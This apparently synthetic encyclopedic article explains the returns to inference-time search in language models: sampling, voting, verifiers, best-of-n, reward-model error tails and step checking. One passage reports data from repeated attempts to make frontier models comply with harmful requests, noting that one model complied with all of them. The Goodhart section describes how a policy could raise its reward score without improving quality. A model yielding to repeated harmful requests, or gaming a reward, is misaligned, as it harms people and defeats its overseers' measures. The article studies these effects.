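# Returns to added inference-time search in language models

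## What inference-time search is and how its returns are measured

Inference-time search uses extra computation to produce, compare or extend candidate solutions while a trained language model answers a question. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same, and only the amount of computation per question changes. Researchers also call it test-time scaling or inference scaling. They mainly study its return curve, which plots a measured outcome, usually accuracy on a set of problems, against the inference budget (the amount of computation allowed).

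A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn about 2.7 times as often as the second at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as often at 0.5. Since every token influences all the later ones, a single different draw early on can lead two runs on the same prompt to different answers.

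Always choosing the most likely token removes random sampling, but some variation remains. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that numerical precision and how a server batches requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the text may diverge.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before giving a final answer. Early users got this behaviour by asking for intermediate steps in the prompt. Developers now train for it, often with reinforcement learning.

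### Four ways to spend more on one question

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling three quarters of the rolls. The baker starts with 84 rolls and sells 63, so the answer is 21. The model could get the multiplication wrong and start from 72 rolls, which gives 18, or it could stop a step early and report 63. Suppose also that five samples (complete answers, each drawn independently) end in 21, 63, 21, 18 and 21.

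Best-of-n draws n samples, scores each one and returns the sample with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to rate the quality of answers. If the reward model scores the sample that ends in 63 highest because its working is neat, the system returns 63 even though the three correct samples were available.

Majority voting ignores the working and counts final answers, so here it returns 21. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency: prompt the model to reason in steps, sample a diverse set of reasoning paths, and return the most frequent answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition, which is that different correct paths tend to meet at one answer while mistakes scatter. The 18 in the baker problem is a mistake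 of the scattering kind. The 63 is more worrying, because the wording of the question invites it, and if three samples out of five fall for it the vote returns 63. (The winner needs only the most votes, so "majority" is a loose name.)

Tree search starts selecting before any answer is complete. The model generates several first steps, say "7 × 12 = 84" and "7 × 12 = 72". A step scorer, which is a model that rates partial solutions, gives the second a low score, so the search drops it and the model generates several continuations of the first. Best-of-n would have used more tokens to finish the wrong solution. But the scorer can misjudge an early step, and Hariri and colleagues note that if the search drops every partial solution that leads to the correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer.

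The last option is a longer reasoning trace within a single attempt. The model writes 63, rereads the question, recognizes that it is about the rolls that remain, and subtracts to get 21. No separate program compares candidates, so the model has to correct its own error. Practical systems often combine several of the four options, for instance by running a tree search and then voting among the finished answers.

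### Producing a correct answer and returning it

In the baker example the model produced a correct answer three times out of five, and the user might still have received 63. Measurement has to keep these two events apart. Coverage, also written pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. Conversion is the share of those covered problems for which the system returns a correct candidate. Delivered accuracy, the share of problems for which the returned answer is correct, is the product of the two:

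delivered accuracy = coverage × conversion

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use this identity to locate where a system loses correct answers. The identity holds for any system that must return one of its own candidates. Suppose coverage is 80% and conversion is 60%. Out of 100 problems, the samples contain a correct answer for 80, and the system returns a correct answer for 48. If a single sample would have been correct on 50 problems, the search has made the system slightly less accurate, even though coverage rose from 50% to 80%. Raising coverage to 90% at the same conversion would bring delivered accuracy to 54%, while raising conversion to 75% at the original coverage would bring it to 60%.

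The two factors also interact. When a problem needs many samples to produce a correct answer, the selector (whatever rule picks the final answer) has to find a rare correct answer among many wrong ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, compare this to finding a needle in a haystack. In one experiment by Hariri and colleagues, a model drew 80 samples per problem on recent mathematics competitions. Coverage was 94.62%, and delivered accuracy after another round of model scoring was 86.56%, which implies a conversion of about 91%.

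An exact checker brings conversion to 100%. Lean, a proof-checking program, can test every candidate proof and return one that works, so coverage and delivered accuracy are equal. Word problems have no such checker, so an experimenter can compute coverage on the baker problem only by comparing the samples with an answer key, and a user who had the key would not need the model. Coverage here is the highest accuracy that even a perfect selector could deliver from the same samples.

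### What counts as the budget

The unit on the horizontal axis of a return curve can determine which method looks best. Counting samples is simplest, but it counts a short answer from a small model the same as a long one from a large model. Counting tokens accounts for length. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps the hardware performs, also accounts for model size. The axis can also show the price a customer pays in dollars.

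Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, re-ran several published methods against plain majority voting with a cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Two of the methods were multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer again after reading one another's answers, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on failed attempts and retries. At equal budgets, voting did better on four of five datasets and tied on the fifth. Its advantage was larger when the budget was measured in tokens rather than queries, because each round of debate includes the text of earlier rounds in its input. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) finds that Reflexion and a related self-revision method do worse than repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

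As a rule of thumb, a model with P parameters performs about 2P FLOPs per generated token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 8 trillion operations on an 8-billion-parameter model and 70 trillion on a 70-billion-parameter one, so the small model can generate almost nine samples with the compute the large model uses for one. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models of these two sizes at equal FLOPs. The small model had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and on formal proofs, but the large model almost always did better on competitive programming.

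They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests to check the fixes. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The DeepSeek run used five times as many samples but cost about a fifth as much.

FLOP counts also leave out memory traffic. To generate each new token, the hardware must read back stored data about all the earlier ones, and on long answers this can take longer than the arithmetic. Small models reduce this traffic less than their size suggests. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Kinetics* that a model with 0.6 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes of such storage for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family needs only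 8 gigabytes. When they counted only FLOPs, the most efficient way to reach high coverage was to draw many samples from small models. When they included memory access, drawing fewer samples from a 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient.

Two searches that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Five answers of 1,000 tokens each have the same total as one answer of 5,000 tokens, but the five can be generated in parallel and finish in about a fifth of the time.

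The compute used to select an answer is easy to overlook. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied a verifier that writes out its reasoning about each candidate up to 32 times and averages the verdicts. It matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each verification could be twice as long as a solution, so by their formula one solution with 32 verifications uses as much compute as 65 solutions without any. When they included verification in the total, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It eventually beat voting by 3.8%, at 128 times the compute.

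Rankings based on dollar cost can change without any technical change, because they depend on model prices. Yang and colleagues report a case in which halving the price of a cheap model made extra samples from it worth considering as an alternative to a single answer from a stronger model.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Most return curves have a logarithmic budget axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. The numbers behind it, invented here for illustration, look like this:

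| Samples per problem | Accuracy | Extra samples for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 10 | 35% | 9 |
| 100 | 50% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 900 |

Each gain of 15 points requires ten times as many additional samples as the last. Accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(budget), where the budget is the number of samples, and a = 20 and b = 15 in the table. The accuracy gained from one more sample is roughly inversely proportional to the number already drawn, so at 100 samples it is about a tenth of what it was at 10.

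In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that needing exponentially more compute for steady gains is usually a sign of brute force, and that the curves Brown and colleagues obtained by plain repeated sampling look much like the one OpenAI published for its o1 model. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the shape of the curve gave little evidence either way. Accuracy also can't keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, because it can't exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped, and the part between roughly 20% and 80% accuracy looks straight.

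If one such curve is shifted to the left of another, the same accuracy costs less by a constant factor. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau more impressive, since either one changes how much accuracy further spending can add. Comparing two curves in these ways requires that their budgets overlap. His example is a chart of o1 and its successor o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. The best o3 score was 88%, against 32% for o1, but o3's high setting used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's low one, and nobody had run the two at equal cost. The essay's dollar figures are also out of date, because Ord (2025) later reported that the estimate for o3's low setting had gone from $20 to $200 per task.

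A logarithmic return is less discouraging when the last few points are valuable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, grants that such a return probably limits everyday use, but suggests there may be thresholds where a single $100,000 query could settle an open research problem that a $100 query could not. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use...*, an Alignment Forum post, objects that the cost per task may be rising only because models are taking on larger tasks. It proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

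### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability theory can be used to derive the shape of a return curve from assumptions, such as that samples are independent and that each problem has a fixed chance of success per sample. The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions, and some have little practical use. For example, Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability will reach 100% coverage with unlimited samples, but this doesn't show whether it takes a hundred samples or more than anyone could generate.

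Experiments with an exact checker measure how fast real models produce correct candidates. The results apply directly to formal proofs, and to programming to the extent that the tests are complete. In other domains, where no exact checker is available, they give an upper limit on the returns to search.

Experiments with a fallible selector measure what a user would receive, but a flat curve may result from either the model or the selector. The cleanest way to isolate the selector's effect is to save one set of candidates and run several selectors on it, as Hariri and colleagues did. Studies of longer reasoning also need to account for question difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues found that models write more on harder questions, so long traces can have low accuracy simply because the questions were hard. A fair test compares short and long traces on the same questions.

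Evaluations of the most capable models use harder tasks, often with tools, and budgets of millions of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much results depend on the protocol. On five of the seven benchmarks, the team ran every model in two conditions. In one, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first success, which amounts to giving the model an exact checker. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The token counts exclude any second model that acted as judge. To compare their results with earlier evaluations, the team had to convert some published limits on turns or minutes into approximate token budgets. Such limits can themselves flatten a performance curve, because a model stopped by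 a turn limit looks the same on the chart as one that would not have improved with more turns.

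## What probability theory predicts about returns

Most of the results below assume that each sample on a given problem has the same probability p of being correct, independent of the other samples. Ordinary repeated sampling fits this assumption well, because the model generates every answer from the same prompt, which doesn't include earlier attempts. A system that adds failed attempts to the prompt doesn't fit it, because p can then change from one attempt to the next.

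### Coverage of one problem and of many

A single sample misses with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage of one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample independently has a probability p = 0.10 of being correct, coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is 65% with ten samples and 99.5% with fifty. Each extra sample cuts the chance that all of them are wrong by a tenth, so that chance falls exponentially. When p is small, an even chance of at least one correct answer takes about 0.7/p samples, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries, that means about 700 and 3,000 samples.

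A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, which makes its average coverage under repeated sampling lower than its average p would suggest. Suppose p is 0.5 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half. Ten samples cover 99.9% of the first half and 9.6% of the second, or 54.7% overall. If every problem had the average p of 0.255, ten samples would cover 94.7%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, proves that for a given average p, any spread in difficulty lowers the coverage from two or more samples.

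The spread also changes the shape of the curve. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common on a benchmark, the average of (1 − p)^n is 1/(n + 1), so the miss rate is 10% after 9 samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold cut in the miss rate takes about ten times as many samples. This is roughly a power law with an exponent of 1, meaning that the miss rate falls approximately in proportion to 1/n. On a single problem with p = 0.5, nine samples bring the miss rate down to about 0.2%, and three more cut it by a factor of eight.

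To see where the power law comes from, consider which problems are still unsolved after n samples. The model has almost certainly solved those with p well above 1/n, so nearly all the misses come from problems with p around 1/n or lower. The miss rate therefore follows the share of problems that are that hard. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1), for some constants C and b, then replacing (1 − p)^n with its close approximation e^(−np) and integrating gives

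miss rate ≈ C · Γ(b) · n^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove this and also, under mild conditions, the converse: a power law in the average can only arise if the density of very hard problems has this form. (They state both results for the negative logarithm of coverage, which is nearly equal to the miss rate once coverage is high.)

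Brown and colleagues had already fitted a power law to the logarithm of coverage, and Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain it. They used the Brown team's samples from the Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems, along with another group's data from repeated attempts to make frontier models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the miss rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average miss rates followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complied with every request within the sampling budget. Its data therefore contained no very hard cases, and its average miss rate fell faster than any power law. This exception is good evidence for the explanation because the theory predicts it.

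If p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, the average miss rate has a formula that holds for every n. The Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and multiplying it by (1 − p)^n only changes β to β + n. The average miss rate is therefore a ratio of two standard integrals, B(α, β + n)/B(α, β), which falls as n^(−α) for large n. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted an equivalent formula to the curves published by Brown and colleagues and found an exponent of roughly 0.35. With that exponent, halving the miss rate takes about 7 times as many samples. The table uses α = 0.35 and β = 5, which gives an average p of 6.5%.

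| Samples per problem | Coverage if p is 6.5% on every problem | Coverage if p varies around the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

In the right-hand column, each of the first three tenfold increases adds between 19 and 33 points. On a logarithmic axis, these gains form the nearly straight stretch that such curves show, even though the chance of solving each individual problem approaches certainty exponentially fast.

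Levi also tried a model in which all problems are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so that the i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent one. With κ = 1, a thousand attempts would be worth about 7.5 independent ones. This model fitted the published curves about as well, so distinguishing correlated attempts from unequal difficulty requires data on single problems. The exponential declines that Schaeffer and colleagues observed are what independent attempts would produce. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 samples per problem in each run. The success rate on a given problem varied barely more between runs than sampling noise would explain (they estimated the correlation at 0.0007). Unequal difficulty is therefore the better explanation for ordinary sampling.

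The hardest problems alone therefore determine how fast coverage grows at large budgets. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches the same result for a linear model simple enough to solve exactly, where the exponent depends only on the distribution of the hardest inputs, as long as the model's predictions have no systematic bias. This makes extrapolation risky, because an experiment with n samples per problem can't measure values of p much below 1/n, and those values determine how coverage grows beyond n. If p is zero on 5% of the problems, coverage stops at 95%, and a curve measured at small budgets may not show this limit.

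Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by fitting a distribution to the observed success rates and computing the curve from it. They use the number of problems with no successes to help estimate the tail. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the coverage curve. But those data followed a power law, so the method still depends on the tail continuing in the same way.

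### What a vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it, so a majority vote converges on the model's most common answer. On any one problem, accuracy approaches 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it isn't. Across a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling.

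Accuracy need not approach this limit steadily. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and p is 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half. With three votes, the correct answer wins if at least two samples are correct, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A similar sum gives the other rows.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.8 | Accuracy where p = 0.45 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
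| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 40.7% | 67.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 37.9% | 67.9% |
| 101 | about 100% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As votes are added, accuracy rises by more than five points and then falls below its starting point, because the two halves of the questions settle at different speeds. Two extra votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote, and such close results soon become rare where p = 0.8. Each further pair of votes has roughly 0.64 times the effect of the previous pair on those questions, but 0.99 times on the questions where p = 0.45. The gains therefore run out after a few votes, while the losses continue for hundreds. By direct calculation, the best odd number of votes is nine. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this two-answer case, which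 yields 8.2 before rounding.

With more than two possible answers, the vote can succeed even when p is below one half. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the vote converges on the correct answer. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 instead, the vote converges on that answer, even though twenty samples contain at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time.

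Both situations are common in the small Llama model's samples. Bay and Yearick report that the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the 500 problems, yet voting solved 45%, because on many others its wrong answers varied too much to outvote the correct one. Coverage from the same 256 samples was 88%. Voting accuracy had almost stopped improving by 64 samples.

The number of votes needed to settle on an answer depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. The leader's expected margin grows in proportion to n, while random variation in the margin grows only as √n, so the leader is very likely to win once n is well above 1/gap². In the example with p = 0.45 the gap is 0.1, so 100 votes still leave some doubt, as the table shows. This assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution of answers. A different prompt or temperature changes that distribution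 and may raise or lower the limit. Bay and Yearick have proposed an experiment to test whether more varied sampling raises it, but haven't run it.

### Resampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier can avoid the vote's limit because it can accept a rare correct answer and reject a common wrong one. Suppose a program draws samples until the verifier accepts one, then returns it. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5% of wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 5%.

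If p = 0.10, then 1,000 samples contain about 100 correct answers, all of which would pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 would pass. So 100 out of 145 acceptable answers, or 69%, are correct. If p = 0.01, the 1,000 samples contain 10 correct answers and 990 wrong ones, of which about 50 would pass, and the share falls to 17%. With f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

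A larger sampling budget makes the program more likely to return an answer, but doesn't change the chance that a returned answer is correct. The program needs only about 7 draws on average in the first case and 17 in the second, so accuracy approaches its ceiling at a small budget. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that no amount of resampling lets a cheap, weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's single answers are correct more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

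The formula is easier to use with odds. A false-positive rate of 5% multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 20. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, which is 69%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, which is 17%. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.2% when p = 0.10 and about 0.11% when p = 0.01. On harder problems, the false-positive rate must fall roughly in proportion to p.

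If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, rejecting correct ones lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct, because the program draws again after each rejection and may then accept a wrong answer. With an exact checker, false rejections are harmless because the program can simply draw again. If the verifier in the first example also rejected half of the correct answers, that share would fall from 69% to 53%.

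The benefit of checking the same answer twice depends on how independent the two verdicts are. If each check passes 5% of wrong answers and the verdicts are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% to 98%. Running a test suite again adds nothing, because it gives the same verdict each time. A model that judges answers falls somewhere in between, because it may accept a neat but wrong solution every time.

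On a benchmark with mixed difficulty, answers accepted late are also less likely to be correct than those accepted early. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.10 and half have p = 0.01, with the original verifier. If it accepts the first sample, that sample is correct 54% of the time. After 20 rejections in a row, the chance that the problem is a hard one has risen from 50% to 87%, and an answer accepted on the next draw is correct only 31% of the time. After only four rejections, the next accepted answer is already more likely to be wrong than right, so if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should stop there even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues use the same reasoning, with parameters from programming tasks, to argue that the best number of attempts is often very small.

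If wrong answers carry no penalty, it is better to keep drawing. In this example, the share of all problems for which the program returns a correct answer rises from 5.5% after one draw to 43% with no limit on the number of draws.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n differs from resampling in that it ranks the candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. To see what ranking can gain, suppose first that the scores are exactly right and follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. The best of n scores is below some value x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the probability that one score is below x. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives

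expected maximum = n ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives this integral as part of a more general formula. The independent writer Gwern notes that it has no exact solution and recommends computing it numerically. The result is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut, (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which reproduces these values to within about 0.01. It gives about 4.9 for a million samples, so going from a thousand samples to a million adds about as much as going from one sample to ten.

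Real scores only partly reflect quality. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, an answer whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected quality only r · s standard deviations above average. The expected gain from selection is therefore r times what a perfect scorer would achieve. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than the mean, which a perfect scorer would achieve with about 12 samples. Improving the scorer can therefore help far more than drawing more samples.

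Quality here is measured on a continuous scale. For problems with a single correct answer, a gain of 1.62 standard deviations doesn't translate directly into a percentage of correct answers, so the earlier formulas are more useful.

Best-of-n also changes what the system tends to write. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is than under the original system, averaged over everything the new system writes. The divergence is zero if the two systems are identical.

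For best-of-n the calculation is short. Replace each score by its rank u, on a scale where 0 is the worst output and 1 the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n samples has density n · u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n. This gives

KL divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

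The formula gives an upper bound because its derivation treats all outputs as distinct. Many papers had used it as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this was wrong. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The system can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, for any n, while the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10. The formula is close to exact for long texts, where each output is very unlikely and duplicates are rare.

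Beirami and colleagues also prove that when an answer is selected from n samples, its win rate, the probability that it scores higher than a fresh sample, is at most n/(n + 1). The fresh sample and the original n are all equally likely to score highest, so the fresh sample does so with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Samples | Gain with perfect scores | Gain at correlation 0.5 | Upper bound on KL divergence | Upper bound on win rate |
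|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The two gains are measured in standard deviations of quality. Most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first ten samples. But the same scorer selects the answer and judges the comparison, so a high win rate is weak evidence of true quality.

Best-of-n is an efficient way to raise the score. If scores are normally distributed, reweighting the model's outputs with a divergence of D can raise the average score by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91, which gives a limit of 3.44 standard deviations, and it achieves 3.24. Another method could therefore add little at the same divergence, although it might use fewer samples.

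### When scoring errors have heavy tails

The shrinkage by a constant factor assumed normally distributed errors. Other error distributions can reduce the gain from selection much more. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when the gain disappears entirely. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an error independent of V. They then study the average quality of outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t rises without limit. This selection rule differs slightly from best-of-n, but raising n has a similar effect to raising t.

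How average quality changes as selection becomes more extreme depends on the tail of the error X, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If they become rare faster than any exponential, as normal errors do, and quality V has no upper bound, average quality rises without limit. If X has a heavy tail, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, average quality falls back to the value for unselected outputs, so extreme selection is no better than drawing one sample at random. This second result requires a technical condition on X slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.

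Whether a very high score indicates a good answer depends on how the scoring error is distributed. If the score is the sum of quality and error, both independent and standard normal, then a score of 6 most likely comes from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, because two moderately rare events are together far more likely than one extremely rare event. A high score therefore still indicates high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a huge score most likely comes from a huge error on an answer of ordinary quality.

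This example compares two errors at finite budgets when quality is standard normal. One error is normal with standard deviation 1. The other exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³ and has a smaller standard deviation, 0.87.

| Share of samples kept | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| best 1 in 36 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| best 1 in 1,260 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| best 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

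Mild selection helps with either scorer. Stronger selection keeps helping with the first scorer but removes almost all of the gain with the second. An ordinary test that measures the typical size of each scorer's errors would have favoured the second.

Kwa and colleagues also show that keeping KL divergence small does not prevent a system from raising its score without improving quality. With the heavy-tailed error above, a system could output texts with errors over 1,000 just 0.1% of the time. This would raise its average score by more than 1 with no improvement in quality, while its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.013. Their main concern is training with a reward model, where optimization could in principle find such a policy. Best-of-n can only pick from samples the model produces, so it would need an enormous number of samples to find errors this rare.

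The evidence so far on whether real reward models behave this way is mildly reassuring. The team examined two open reward models, based on networks of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous on 30,000 strings of random tokens. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only small rewards. However, 16,000 texts are too few to reveal much about one-in-a-million errors, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

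The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument in either direction, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. Reward models may make their largest errors on particular kinds of answers, such as long or confident ones. If those answers are also worse than average, selecting by score could give worse results than sampling at random, even with light tails. Limiting the range of the score rules out arbitrarily large errors, but many wrong answers can still score near the maximum.

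### Checking each step

All the methods so far judge finished answers. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A chain of ten steps is then right with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With an exact checker for final answers, a program needs 1,024 chains on average to find a right one, which is 10,240 sampled steps if it finishes every chain.

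A program with a perfect step checker redraws each step until the checker accepts it, then moves on to the next. If a solution has ten steps and each draw is right with probability 1/2, each step takes two draws on average and the whole solution takes about 20. In general, a solution with L steps, each right with probability q, takes an average of L/q step draws, which grows in proportion to L. Without step checking, it takes an average of 1/q^L complete chains, which grows exponentially with L. For twenty steps at the same probability of 1/2, that is 40 step draws compared with about a million chains.

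Step checking saves the most compute on long problems with unreliable steps. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, the complete chain is right 35% of the time. The program then needs to sample about 29 steps to solve the problem without a step checker, and about 11 with one. But each sampled step requires a check, which may take as much compute as the step itself, so the saving could disappear.

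With a fallible step checker, the false-positive ceiling applies at every step. If the checker accepts all right steps and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted step is right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. All ten steps are right with probability 0.91^10, or 39%. The program also finishes slightly sooner, after about 18 draws, because it no longer redraws every wrong step. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise the share of correct chains to 91%. At a rate of 10% and fifty steps, fewer than 1 in 100 finished chains would be correct, so longer solutions need proportionally more accurate step checkers.

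Even the step checker with a 10% error rate is very useful if an exact checker examines the final answer. At 39% success per chain, the program needs about 2.6 chains of 18 draws each, or 47 step draws. This is more than twice as many as with a perfect step checker, but over 200 times fewer than with complete chains alone.

Several of the calculation's assumptions favour step checking. It treats all steps as equally hard and independent, so every attempt at a step has the same chance of being right. It also assumes that the checker can recognize a right step. In mathematics, a valid step can bring the solution no closer, and a checker that looks only for errors would accept it. A program that commits to one accepted step at a time can't return from such a dead end, which is a reason to keep several partial solutions, as beam search does. Finally, the calculation assumes that any wrong step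 is fatal to a complete chain. If a model can correct its own mistakes, it succeeds more often than q^L, and an outside step checker has a smaller advantage.

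## Experiments that count any correct sample

Brown and colleagues measured how coverage on real benchmarks grows as the number of samples per problem increases, up to 10,000. Much of the later work on coverage builds on their results, and some of it reanalyses the same samples.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The study used five sets of problems. It took 128 random problems each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems) and compared final answers with a key. The 130 problems in MiniF2F-MATH require formal proofs, which Lean checks. CodeContests requires programs that pass hidden test cases, and SWE-bench Lite requires software fixes that pass a project's unit tests.

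Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted each problem in the first four sets 10,000 times. SWE-bench issues need longer inputs than these models accept, so the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with software for navigating and editing code. One sample on this benchmark is a whole session of exchanges between the model and that software. The team stopped at 250 samples per issue to limit costs.

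A single large batch of samples gives the entire curve. If N samples on a problem include C correct ones, then the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct sample is

coverage at k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

and the benchmark's coverage is the average over problems. With 2 correct samples out of 10, for example, coverage at k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Coverage rose on all five tasks, and with enough samples each of the three models exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score. The team also tested smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests.

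| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

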